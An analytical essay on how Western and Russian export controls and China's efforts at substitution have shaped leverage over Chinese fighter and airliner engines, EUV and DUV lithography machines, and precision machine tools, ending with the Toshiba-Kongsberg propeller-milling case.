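Western governments embargoed arms sales to China after the Tiananmen Square massacre in 1989, although Britain interpreted the embargo loosely enough for Rolls-Royce to keep exporting Spey engines for a time. China turned to Russia and signed a military technology agreement with it in 1992. Holderness and colleagues describe how Russia provided a licence and entire assembly lines for its Su-27 fighter. Russian advisers worked inside the Chinese factories, where they could see problems that Rolls-Royce's experts had only heard about.

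China also bought finished engines. It imported four Russian AL-31F engines in 2001 and 45 a year by 2011. Russia agreed to build a facility where China could maintain and repair AL-31s. Meanwhile, Chinese engineers were reverse engineering the Su-27's technology, which became the basis of a Chinese engine, the WS-10. In 2019 an official at Rostec, the Russian state defence conglomerate, publicly complained about the copying. By then, Russian sales had given China years to improve its own engine without grounding its fighters.

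Chinese intelligence officers also sought know-how in the West. One of them, Xu Yanjun, targeted experts at aerospace companies, seeking manufacturing data and wanting the experts to talk with Chinese engineers. This made sense if the missing knowledge was tacit. Even so, Holderness and colleagues concluded that China had not yet turned stolen information into competitive engines, and that its engines had historically lagged Western ones by roughly thirty years.

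The WS-10 has since become good enough for China's most important fighter, the J-20. A version with Chinese engines made its public debut in 2021, according to Li (2026) in *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A, J-20S*. *新世代ステルス戦闘機「殲20」「殲20A」「殲20S」の違いは何か？* (2026), on the Japanese edition of the People's Daily website (人民網日本語版), describes a complete switch from imported to Chinese engines in the J-20 family. State media have an obvious interest in this story, but Western observers broadly agree. Newdick (2026) writes in *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* that a version of the WS-10 became the main engine for production aircraft. In *China's J-15 naval jet appears with indigenous WS-10 engines*, Kadidal and Narayanan identified what appeared to be another version on a naval fighter and thought it might end China's dependence on Russia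 for combat engines.

The more powerful WS-15 has been much slower to arrive. China began developing it in the late 1990s, and it first flew on a J-20 in 2022, according to a Chinese expert whom Holderness and colleagues cite. Its designers were reportedly aiming for 40,000 pounds of thrust, compared with 32,000 to 35,000 for the best versions of the WS-10. The extra power should let the J-20 fly supersonically for long periods without its afterburner, which uses fuel very quickly by injecting it into the exhaust. On 4 December 2026 two upgraded J-20As rehearsed for the Zhuhai air show, and Newdick identified their engines as WS-10s from the nozzles. It is unclear whether any aircraft outside testing have the WS-15, or how many.

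Newdick suggests that the WS-15 may still have problems, or that the air force may consider the latest WS-10 sufficient. The second possibility is worse for any supplier hoping to regain leverage, because an air force content with the WS-10 has no urgent need for a foreign engine, even a much better one.

### An engine for the C919

China has no such fallback for the C919, which entered commercial service in 2023. Many airliners offer a choice of engines, but The Air Current describes the C919 as wholly reliant on one, CFM's LEAP-1C. China plans to replace it with the CJ-1000A, from the state-owned Aero Engine Corporation of China.

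According to AirInsight, the corporation completed the first CJ-1000A in late 2017, ran it in May 2018 and later aimed to certify it in 2025, but missed that date. Perrett's *AECC Aiming To Certify C919 Engine In 2027* cites an industry source who thought further delays were probable. By the end of November 2026 the engine had passed most of its certification tests, and 于, relaying a South China Morning Post report, writes that certification is expected in 2027 or 2028. Test flights on the C919 and recertification of the aircraft would follow. Kok's *Why China is racing to develop its own commercial jet engine* (2026) reports that analysts expect mass production around 2030.

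The designers want the CJ-1000A to burn 7 percent less fuel than the LEAP-1C. That is ambitious for a first large civil engine, and only airline service will show whether they have succeeded. China's regulator has already certified a smaller civil engine, the AES100 (Global Times, *China's homegrown AES100 engine completes first flight test using domestically produced SAF*, 2026). But the AES100 is a 1,000-kilowatt turboshaft, built to drive a rotor, so its certification is little evidence of how well a large turbofan will last on an airliner.

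### The 2025 suspension

In late May 2025, during a trade dispute, the Trump administration suspended licences for aviation exports to China, including the C919's LEAP-1C engine. It restored them in early July as part of an exchange involving rare earths. Comac, which makes the C919, had planned to deliver 75 of the aircraft that year but cut the target to 25 and delivered 15.

The suspension can explain only part of the shortfall, because it lasted only about five weeks. Five weeks of production is about seven aircraft at a rate of 75 a year, and fewer than three at 25 a year. The loss could be smaller if Comac had engines in stock, or larger if the interruption upset other suppliers' schedules. But even a loss of about 20 aircraft, three times the higher estimate, would be only a third of the 60 missing. The original target was also very optimistic, since Comac had delivered only about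 a dozen C919s in 2024. Kok counts more than 1,000 orders, so demand was not the problem.

Comac's deliveries have remained low since the licences were restored. The aviation research firm CAPA's *What's behind COMAC's slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?* puts the fall in 2026 at 35 percent. It names unreliable access to foreign components as one cause, alongside immature aircraft programmes and production that has not reached the planned scale. These problems reinforce each other, because workers who are still learning to build an aircraft need a steady supply of parts to practise on. Nobody outside Comac can say exactly how much each problem contributes to the shortfall.

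American officials have since used the same dependence less abruptly. ch-aviation's *US caps aircraft parts exports to COMAC* reports that the Commerce Department began limiting the number of parts it licensed for Comac in autumn 2026. The purpose was to prevent stockpiling, according to *美国放缓飞机零部件对华出口 贸易谈判筹码显著加强* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 中财网. A manufacturer with two years of parts in stock can withstand an embargo for up to two years. Rationing lets the United States keep selling parts to Comac while ensuring that a cut-off would hurt the company quickly.

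Canada treated another Chinese aircraft, the MA700 regional turboprop, more severely. It refused to let Pratt & Whitney Canada export the engine that the MA700's designers had chosen. The programme stalled, and China turned to a domestic engine that was still in development. The damage is easier to attribute than in the C919's case because the MA700 had no approved engine. But a lasting refusal gives the buyer no reason to offer anything in return, so Canada gained little leverage from it.

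### How much leverage remains

The argument that foreign leverage has eroded is strongest for fighters. In 2001, a supplier could have hampered China's air force by ending sales of combat engines, whereas today the J-20 would keep flying. Most of the lost leverage was Russia's, because Western governments had largely given up theirs with the 1989 embargo. Older Chinese fighters still use Russian engines, however, and Holderness and colleagues found that Chinese engine factories relied on imported five-axis machine tools.

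Civil leverage could shrink too, even if the CJ-1000A doesn't beat the LEAP. The Chinese government can certify the engine itself and tell state-owned airlines to fly it, and CAPA thinks demand from Chinese airlines could sustain Comac's production even without exports. Wang Jian, a former chief engineer at a China Southern Airlines base quoted by 于, says the aim is to guarantee supply and give airlines another option, not to replace every imported engine. If mass production begins around 2030, the replacement time for the C919's engine is now about four years. The 2025 suspension probably strengthened Beijing's resolve to finish the engine.

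Most Chinese airliners, however, are Boeings and Airbuses, and a certified CJ-1000A would not help their operators. Fitting the engine would require redesigning and recertifying the aircraft, which would be very hard without the manufacturers' help. Replacing the aircraft with C919s would also be slow, since China Eastern's 101 new Airbuses alone equal almost seven years of C919 deliveries at the 2025 rate.

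China's negotiators evidently see the danger of depending on American parts. They have asked for several years of guaranteed spare parts for 200 Boeing aircraft, and the United States has been reluctant to agree because it regards the parts as leverage for future concessions, according to officials and other sources in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aims to leverage US aircraft-part exports to China*. Withholding the parts would also hurt the United States, since airlines have less reason to buy another Boeing if they doubt they can maintain it. But the dependence will last for decades, because an airliner delivered in 2026 will probably still need parts in the 2040s.

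## EUV lithography

Only ASML of the Netherlands can build extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines in series, according to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*. These machines print the patterns of the most advanced chips using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Most cost €160–200 million each, and the newest type costs about €350 million. ASML has never shipped one to China, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*.

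### How a scanner prints a chip

Chipmakers build a chip from dozens of patterned layers on a wafer, a disc of silicon. For each layer, they coat the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive film. A lithography machine, or scanner, shines light onto a mask that carries the pattern and projects the pattern onto the film at a quarter of its original size. The scanner prints a rectangle of at most 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, sweeping a narrow band of light across it, and repeats this until it has covered the wafer. A chemical then washes away part of the film, and other machines etch the bare silicon or deposit material on it.

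A simple rule gives the smallest feature that a scanner can print:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus onto the wafer. It cannot exceed 1 in air, but immersion scanners put a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises it to 1.35. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the angle of the light, the design of the mask and the quality of the photoresist. For a pattern of repeated lines, k1 cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. With a realistic k1 of 0.3, the rule gives these results:

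| Scanner | Wavelength | NA | Smallest feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry DUV | 193 nm | 0.93 | 62 nm |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7 nm |

The wavelength of EUV light is fourteen times shorter than that of deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, but the features it prints are only about three and a half times smaller because EUV optics have a much lower numerical aperture.

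Even with k1 at its limit of 0.25, an immersion DUV scanner cannot print lines narrower than about 36 nanometres in one exposure. The finest lines on a "7-nanometre" chip are roughly 15 to 20 nanometres wide (the name is a marketing label). Chipmakers can still make such chips with immersion scanners by multiple patterning, which builds one layer from several rounds of exposure or etching. Each round takes time and adds another chance of a defect or a misaligned pattern, so the cost per working chip rises.

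### Inside an EUV machine

An EUV machine makes its light from tin. A generator fires about 50,000 molten droplets a second, each roughly a third as wide as a human hair, through a vacuum chamber. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a disc. A much stronger pulse, from a carbon dioxide laser made by the German firm Trumpf, then turns the disc into a plasma that reaches a few hundred thousand degrees and gives off EUV light. Both pulses have to hit a target moving at about 80 metres a second.

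A bowl-shaped mirror called the collector gathers the light and focuses it into the rest of the machine. The exploding tin spatters the collector, so the machine blows hydrogen past it to carry the tin away as a gas. The light's whole path has to be in a near-vacuum because air absorbs EUV light. Glass absorbs it too, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses.

Ordinary metal mirrors reflect almost no EUV light that hits them head-on. The German firm Zeiss therefore makes mirrors from forty or more pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers. Each pair is about 7 nanometres thick, roughly half the wavelength. Every boundary between layers reflects a little light, and at this thickness the small reflections add up to about 70 percent of the light. The mirrors also have to be so smooth that if one were as large as the Earth, its biggest bump would be the size of a toy car, according to heise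 online.

Several mirrors shape the beam and direct it onto the mask, which is a mirror with a pattern of light-absorbing material on top. Six more mirrors shrink the image and project it onto the wafer. The wafer lies on a stage that floats on magnetic fields. During an exposure the mask moves four times as fast as the wafer, and the two have to stay synchronised to within about a nanometre, or the new layer will not line up with the one below.

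Before exposing each wafer, the scanner uses sensors on a second stage to measure the wafer's alignment marks and surface height. It uses these measurements to correct its focus and position as it prints, and it processes more than 150 wafers an hour.

### Why integration is the barrier

Small weaknesses in the parts of such a machine multiply. Suppose the light meets four mirrors before the mask and six after it, which makes eleven reflections including the mask. If each reflects 70 percent of the light, the share that reaches the wafer is

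0.70^11 ≈ 0.020, or about 2 percent.

If each reflects 65 percent, the share is

0.65^11 ≈ 0.0088, or less than 0.9 percent.

A manufacturer whose mirrors each reflect 65 percent of the light instead of 70 percent ends up with less than half as much light, so it would need a source 2.3 times as powerful to print at the same speed. A more powerful source creates more tin debris and heats the mirrors more, which distorts them. One supplier's shortfall therefore makes the other suppliers' work harder. Replacing one mirror with one as good as Zeiss's would help little, since raising a single reflection from 65 to 70 percent yields only 8 percent more light.

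Reliability multiplies in the same way. An EUV machine has about 100,000 parts. Suppose that they fail independently and that the machine works only if all of them do. If each part is 99.99 percent reliable, the chance of a working machine is

0.9999^100,000 ≈ 0.00005, or about one in 22,000.

If each is 99.9999 percent reliable, the chance is

0.999999^100,000 ≈ 0.90.

Real machines tolerate some faults because many parts are not critical, software corrects small errors, and technicians replace worn parts. But the calculation shows why a machine can rarely run even when all its parts pass inspection. Finding the remaining faults takes years of operation, preferably in customers' factories.

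Customers also depend on ASML after buying a machine. Its engineers help install and regularly maintain the machines, and heise online reports that the machines would not be worth much to a Chinese buyer without this support.

### How ASML came to be alone

EUV lithography began outside ASML. Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, projected early images with EUV light in the mid-1980s, and American laboratories soon took up the idea. In 1997 a group of chipmakers led by Intel agreed to put about $250 million into EUV research at three US national laboratories.

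Nikon and Canon, the Japanese firms that had led the lithography market, were obvious candidates to turn the research into a product, but American officials and politicians did not want Japanese competitors to benefit from publicly funded work. ASML was allowed to join in return for promising to do research and buy components in the United States. In 2001 it bought Silicon Valley Group, the last large American maker of scanners.

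According to heise online, ASML had a working prototype in 2001 and began installing machines at research partners in 2006. It almost ran out of money before Samsung and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, introduced the first commercial EUV processes in 2018 and 2019.

ASML survived the development of EUV partly because it was winning the DUV market, where two decades of steady improvements in yield and throughput let it push aside Nikon and Canon (Sterling, *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*). Its customers also paid for EUV directly. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought 23 percent of ASML for about €3.9 billion and promised another €1.4 billion for research. They helped create a monopoly they would later have to buy from, presumably because they thought there would otherwise be no EUV machine at all.

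The light source delayed the project longest. Cymer, a San Diego company, repeatedly missed its targets, and around 2011 its sources produced only about ten watts when chipmakers wanted 250. ASML bought Cymer in 2013. In 2016 it agreed to pay €1 billion for almost a quarter of Zeiss's chip optics business, which is still ASML's only supplier of some of the mirrors.

Nikon and Canon had their own EUV programmes but gave them up before they had a product to sell. Their shrinking DUV sales made such a long project harder to afford. A second supplier would also have to spend billions to win part of a small market, around fifty machines a year. ASML's position therefore rests on the kind of assets Teece described, which are slow to build and useful for little else.

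This history also determines which governments have leverage. The Netherlands licenses ASML's exports, Germany could block exports of the mirrors, and the United States claims authority over machines that contain American technology, such as Cymer's light source. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, ordered an EUV machine in 2018. The Dutch government, under American pressure, let the export licence lapse the following year.

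### China's EUV prototype

Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year, partly with components from older ASML systems. The Taiwanese research firm TrendForce summarised the report in *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025). The prototype generated EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 more realistic.

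Former ASML engineers, working under false names, developed the machine by reverse engineering. In 2019, China had begun a recruitment drive that offered overseas chip experts signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help with buying a home. One recruit was Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light-source technology. Huawei coordinates the wider effort, which involves thousands of engineers. About a hundred recent graduates take apart and reassemble ASML components. A source told Reuters that the project would have been nearly impossible without the former ASML staff.

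China acquired much of ASML's tacit knowledge by hiring a whole team of its engineers. But ASML's engineers know how to assemble an EUV machine, not how Zeiss makes its mirrors, and China's prototype lags most in its optics. The prototype also reportedly contains export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Second-hand and smuggled parts may be enough for one prototype, but a production line needs a steady supply.

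ASML took seventeen or eighteen years to get from its first prototype to commercial use. At that pace, China would reach commercial use in about 2042. China should be faster, because it knows that the design works and can study finished machines. The 2028 and 2030 targets are also for working chips, which come before mass production at a tolerable cost.

In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai company founded in 2024, presented a prototype of an EUV light source alone, with an output of 15 watts. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reports the company's claim that 90 percent of it is Chinese-made and puts mass production three to five years away. ASML was already using 250-watt sources in 2018 (HardverFokusz.hu, *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be*, 2026) and has since raised the power well beyond that.

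The earlier calculation shows how much this matters. Exposing a whole wafer at a typical dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre takes about 21 joules of light. If the mirrors and mask were the only losses, each layer would need this much exposure time:

| Source | Mirrors reflecting 70% | Mirrors reflecting 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 250 watts | 4 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 15 watts | 71 seconds | 161 seconds |

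Real machines lose more light than this, and the two companies may not measure power at the same point. Still, a weak source and slightly worse mirrors would together make exposure almost forty times slower.

Langdao would also need a much stronger laser. The company's specifications in EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) list a 1,000-watt drive laser, so 250 watts of EUV light would take about 17 kilowatts at the same efficiency. They also list more than 100 hours of continuous operation, or about four days, whereas a chip factory runs all year. Cymer's sources had similar power to Langdao's around 2011, and ASML needed about six more years to reach 250 watts, even with a nearly complete machine to test them in.

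Experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks China's announcements may be meant partly to persuade the United States and its allies that export restrictions are pointless. A Chinese 193-nanometre machine caused similar excitement a few years ago, but he has not heard of anyone using it in mass production. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, points to domestic motives, since state-backed projects must show results and publicity attracts funding.

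*Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), makes the same argument about an electron-beam machine that officials in Hangzhou promoted. Such machines can draw very fine lines, but only point by point, which is far too slow for mass production.

These are good reasons to discount Langdao's publicity, but they apply less to the prototype that Reuters described. Its builders were working under false names and had announced nothing. The report relied on anonymous sources, who could be wrong, but nobody was using it to attract funding.

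Money does not seem to be China's main obstacle. CSIS mentions an announced Chinese investment of $43 billion in EUV lithography, while ASML says it spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over seventeen years. CSIS expects much of the Chinese money to go to duplicated or unworkable projects.

François-Xavier Bouvignies, an analyst at the Swiss bank UBS, wrote in September 2026 that China seemed to be at a similar stage to ASML in 2004, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*. In 2004 ASML had an early EUV prototype and was shipping its first immersion scanners, so the comparison fits both technologies fairly well. If it holds for EUV, China would be fourteen or fifteen years from commercial use at ASML's pace. China could plausibly produce a working EUV chip by 2030, but building a replacement machine that a factory can rely on will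 probably take closer to ten years than four.

### Chinese immersion scanners

China is much closer to replacing immersion DUV machines. In July 2026 a source told Reuters that the state-owned Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group had begun mass-producing such machines (Potkin, *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*). Aishengna, founded in August 2023, has registered capital of 7 billion yuan, about $1 billion. It has absorbed teams from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), long China's main maker of scanners, and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei.

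The Information, a technology news site, reported that Aishengna would make about five machines in 2026, which is few for "mass production", and about 20 in 2027. ASML shipped 131 immersion systems in 2025, so it ships about as many in ten weeks as Aishengna plans to make in those two years.

Reuters' source said the machines also need more testing and are far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan analysts wrote that what counts in a factory is "yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs" (overlay is how accurately one layer lines up with another). Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant quoted in *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026), distinguishes delivering a machine from qualifying it for round-the-clock, year-round production.

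The planned customers matter more than the number of machines. Aishengna is due to deliver its first scanners to the contract chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory-chip maker CXMT, whose engineers will find faults that no test in Aishengna's workshop would reveal. SMEE never had much of this feedback from customers. Even in its strongest category, scanners for older types of chips, CSIS puts SMEE's share of the world market at only 4 percent.

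### Did export controls buy time or create a competitor?

Supporters of export controls can point out that China still has no usable EUV machine, seven years after the Dutch licence lapsed. Its 7-nanometre chips do not contradict this because, according to CSIS, SMIC made them with DUV machines it had stockpiled from ASML before the restrictions. If SMIC had received the EUV machine it ordered in 2018, it would probably have bought more and learned to use them at about the same time as its foreign competitors.

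Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese toolmakers the customers they had lacked. A chipmaker would normally avoid an inferior scanner because it lowers productivity and raises the cost of every chip. Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher affiliated with the Leiden Asia Center, told Sterling that the controls had "successfully created a business case for Chinese lithography". Chinese firms no longer trust the supply of Dutch machines, she said, and "for Chinese customers it may be this or nothing". ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has also warned that limiting sales will make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster. He may be right, though he has an interest in making this argument because ASML expects about €9 billion of revenue from China in 2026.

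Both arguments can be true, because they concern different things. Beijing already wanted to make scanners before the export controls. CSIS notes that lithography was a priority in a national technology plan (from 2006). The controls changed the behaviour of Chinese chipmakers, who now have a reason to buy domestic machines and help improve them. The learning formula predicts this effect when an embargo removes the incumbent from the market.

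The EUV controls look worthwhile for the countries imposing them. They have denied China the machines for seven years, and a usable substitute is probably still years away. They have also strengthened China's effort to build its own, which is a real drawback, but without the controls China would already have the machines.

The case for the DUV controls is weaker. The Netherlands has restricted the better immersion machines since 2023, but China has kept buying the others and provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025. Chinese chipmakers have therefore had years to equip their factories with ASML's machines while expecting a stricter ban. That expectation gives them a reason to support Aishengna, and the machines they have already bought would reduce the harm from a ban.

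### The MATCH Act

The US Congress is considering a bill to stop adversaries from buying "chokepoint" chipmaking equipment that they cannot build themselves, which is how its Senate sponsors describe their aim in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. Members introduced the bill in April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to the American Institute of Physics' page on the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. The bill also has a commercial motive. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* notes that China can now buy from foreign suppliers what American firms may not sell it.

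The bill would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to impose the restrictions itself. According to Manufacturing Dive, it would do so by expanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which the United States claims jurisdiction over foreign products that use American software, technology or components. ASML could hardly avoid the rule by removing American parts, because its EUV light sources come from San Diego and it has no other supplier for them.

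The Dutch foreign ministry has called such extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". In early December Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

The MATCH Act had not become law by 5 December 2026, but its chances had improved. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had just backed adding a group of export-control bills to the annual defence bill. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), the MATCH Act was one of them, and Scott's approval was the last needed to attach it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. If the president signs this one in late December and the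 150 days start immediately, allies will have until about late May 2027.

Negotiators have softened the rules on servicing so that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being banned outright. This arguably gives Washington more leverage than a ban would. China's chip factories depend on hundreds of ASML machines that need regular maintenance, so Washington could ask for something in return for each permit. A complete ban would give up that leverage, as Canada did when it blocked exports of the engine for China's MA700 airliner.

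Aishengna's progress will determine how long this leverage lasts. Its planned 25 machines could not keep China's chip industry running without ASML. But if they work well enough for SMIC to order a hundred more, China will be able to build its own immersion DUV equipment, and the sponsors' argument for restricting that equipment will be much weaker.

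## Precision machine tools

Dozens of firms in several countries make the precision machine tools that cut turbine blades, missile parts and ship propellers, whereas only ASML sells EUV machines. MarketPublishers' *Global High End CNC Machine Market Growth 2026-2032* estimates that manufacturers made about 22,000 high-end machine tools in 2025, at an average price of around $1.2 million. A few established makers still dominate this market, but their governments have had much more trouble controlling who uses these tools than who uses EUV machines.

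Machine tools shape metal and other hard materials. *War Machine* (2024), a study of Russian procurement by the Washington research group C4ADS, lists turning, milling and drilling as the most common operations. A lathe turns the workpiece against a cutting tool, a milling machine moves a spinning cutter across it, and a drill makes holes. In a computer numerical control (CNC) machine, a controller converts a program into signals for the motors and uses sensors to correct their movements.

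A three-axis machine moves the cutter left and right, forwards and backwards, and up and down, but always points it in the same direction. To reach another side, an operator has to unclamp the part, turn it and clamp it again, and it never sits in exactly the same position. A five-axis machine adds two rotations, so it can cut several sides without anyone reclamping the part. It can also keep the cutter at the right angle to a twisted surface, such as a propeller or a compressor blade for a jet engine. All five axes have to move together, and if one lags, the cutter gouges the part.

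### Inherited accuracy

A machine tool copies its own errors into the parts it cuts. If the rail that guides the cutter bends by 10 micrometres over a metre, the cut surface will bend too. A factory that used this machine to make rails for new machines would pass the error on. Builders of precise machines therefore need other precise machines, and even more precise instruments to check the results. Established makers have built up both over decades, while an entrant usually has to buy them from its future competitors.

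Toolmakers can build a precise machine without already having one, as the makers of the first must have done. In one method, which the British engineer Joseph Whitworth promoted in the nineteenth century, a worker rubs three metal plates together in pairs and scrapes away the high spots. The method needs three plates because two can fit each other perfectly when one is hollow and the other domed, whereas three can all fit one another only if they are flat. Workers still hand-scrape the sliding surfaces of some of the best machines, removing a few micrometres at a time. A new entrant can also gain accuracy this way, but the work is slow and the skill is largely tacit.

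### An error budget

Designers track accuracy with an error budget, a list of everything that could put the cutter in the wrong place. Heat is often the largest item. A one-metre steel part grows by about 11.5 micrometres for each kelvin it warms. If cutting makes the part two kelvin warmer than the machine's measuring scale, and the machine cuts it to exactly one metre, it will be 23 micrometres too short after it cools, about a third of the width of a human hair.

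Small angles matter as well. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. If a rotary axis tilts by five arcseconds too much, a point 100 millimetres from the pivot moves by

100 mm × tan(5″) ≈ 0.0024 mm, or 2.4 micrometres.

The error grows with distance. The same tilt would cause an error of about 110 micrometres at the blade tip of a propeller nine metres across.

Here is a simplified budget for a one-metre steel part, with plausible figures for a good five-axis machine:

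| Source of error | Micrometres |
|---|---|
| Part half a kelvin warmer than the scale | 5.8 |
| First rotary axis, five arcseconds at 100 mm | 2.4 |
| Second rotary axis, the same | 2.4 |
| Linear scales | 3.0 |
| Spindle lengthening as it warms | 3.0 |
| Cutter bending and wearing | 3.0 |

If all the errors acted in the same direction, they would add up to almost 20 micrometres. Independent errors partly cancel, so designers usually take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 8.5 micrometres. Scales twice as accurate would reduce this only to 8.1. Keeping the part within 0.1 kelvin of the scale's temperature would reduce it to 6.3, which is why precision factories spend so much on air conditioning.

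As with EUV machines, one excellent component does little to improve a machine tool's overall accuracy. But lower accuracy matters much less in machine tools. If every error in the table doubled, the machine would still be accurate to 17 micrometres, which is ample for making artillery shells. A lithography machine with comparable shortcomings might print no working chips. Buyers can therefore use inferior machine tools for many purposes, including military ones.

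### Who makes the machines

Several components limit a machine's accuracy. The spindle holds the spinning cutter, and its bearings must keep it centred at thousands of turns a minute. The controller reads the position of each axis from linear scales, which are strips with very fine markings. Compensation software corrects errors that the manufacturer has measured with lasers, but only if they recur predictably. Germany's Siemens and Heidenhain and Japan's Fanuc are the best-known suppliers of controllers, and Heidenhain is also a leading maker of scales. Schaeffler of Germany and NSK of Japan make precision bearings, and Switzerland's Fischer makes spindles.

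The main builders of complete five-axis machines include DMG Mori (Germany and Japan), Mazak, Okuma and Makino (Japan), Hermle and Grob (Germany), and GF Machining Solutions (Switzerland). European, Japanese and American makers hold about 70 percent of the global high-end market, according to Jiemian's *From Istanbul to Shanghai, buyers chase China's machine tool boom*. That is well below 85 percent, a share that Clayton and colleagues think leaves a target with a meaningful alternative, but the very best machines have fewer alternatives than the 70 percent figure suggests.

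China is strong in ordinary machine tools but still depends on imports for the best ones. Its machine-tool industry exported $23.18 billion of goods in 2025, while the country imported $10.3 billion, including $3.49 billion from Japan and $2.42 billion from Germany, according to Chinese trade-association figures published by AMT, the American manufacturers' association. Prices show the difference in quality better than these totals do. In 2021 the average machine tool that China exported cost about $300, while the average one it imported cost $76,700 (China Briefing's *China's Machine Tool Industry*). The export average presumably includes many small workshop tools.

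All About Industries reports that Chinese factories make only about 20 percent of the high-end CNC machines the country uses, and state media expect that share to reach 60 percent by 2030. These percentages are hard to check because, as CIC's *China's CNC Machine Tool Industry Report* points out, China has no official standard for what counts as "high-end". Jiemian cites an estimate that Chinese machines can now meet around 90 percent of market demand, which is compatible with the 20 percent figure because most jobs do not need a high-end machine.

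Kede, a Chinese maker of five-axis machines, also builds its own controllers (Bork, *Kede CNC Builds the AI Brain for China's Five-Axis Machines*). Sun (2025) complains that Western governments let China buy outdated machines while withholding the best, and that this trapped its industry in a cycle of importing, falling behind and importing again. If so, the exports protected the incumbents better than a full embargo would have, because they left Chinese makers short of customers to learn from. Chinese factories are now under increasing pressure to buy domestic machines when the quality is roughly comparable, which should help Chinese makers improve.

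### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In 1981 Japan's Toshiba Machine Company agreed to sell the Soviet Union four milling machines for ship propellers. Each was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could move along nine axes at once, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the controllers and software.

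Western governments and Japan coordinated their export controls through a committee called Cocom, which barred the sale of machines with three or more independent axes. Toshiba Machine told Japanese officials that its machines had only two axes. In 1983 it sold the Soviet Union four more machines for making propellers, which had five axes and were disguised as drilling machines. The eight machines cost $28.1 million in total.

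Wrubel's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (1989) explains that the Soviet Union sought such machines after an American spy, John Walker, revealed that the US Navy was tracking Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. The sellers also provided training. Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips to install the first four machines, and Soviet engineers visited Japan four times. At the Baltic Shipyard in Leningrad, Soviet technicians watched the installation by day and repeated it nearby at night, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale*. This was a far better way to acquire tacit knowledge than China's approach with the Spey, which kept Rolls-Royce's experts out of the factory.

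How much the machines quietened Soviet submarines is still disputed. A Pentagon source told the Monitor that they had advanced Soviet propeller development by seven to ten years, and that making up for it would cost the United States $25–30 billion. Other estimates of the damage ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. The naval analyst Norman Polmar thought it highly unlikely that the machines had affected the newest classes, the Sierra and Akula. The first of these submarines were in the water by mid-1984, but a manager at the trading company that arranged the sale said the machines were not ready until that autumn. A Japanese defence critic noted that Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since about 1980.

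Toshiba said its workers had seen French propeller-milling machines already in the Soviet Union. An American official replied that Soviet submarines became silent only after Toshiba's machines arrived (Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*).

*The Third Battle* (Coté, 2003), a history of American anti-submarine warfare, offers a way to reconcile most of this evidence. The Victor III submarine of 1978 was already much quieter, probably because its designers had isolated the machinery from the hull, but American sonar could still pick up low-frequency tones from its propeller. Coté writes that the nine-axis machines let the Soviet Union make propellers with swept-back blades, which weaken these tones, and that the Akula combined such a propeller with isolated machinery. On this account, the machines helped finish a quieting programme that was well under way. The launch dates do not rule this out, since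 a shipyard can change a propeller after launch.

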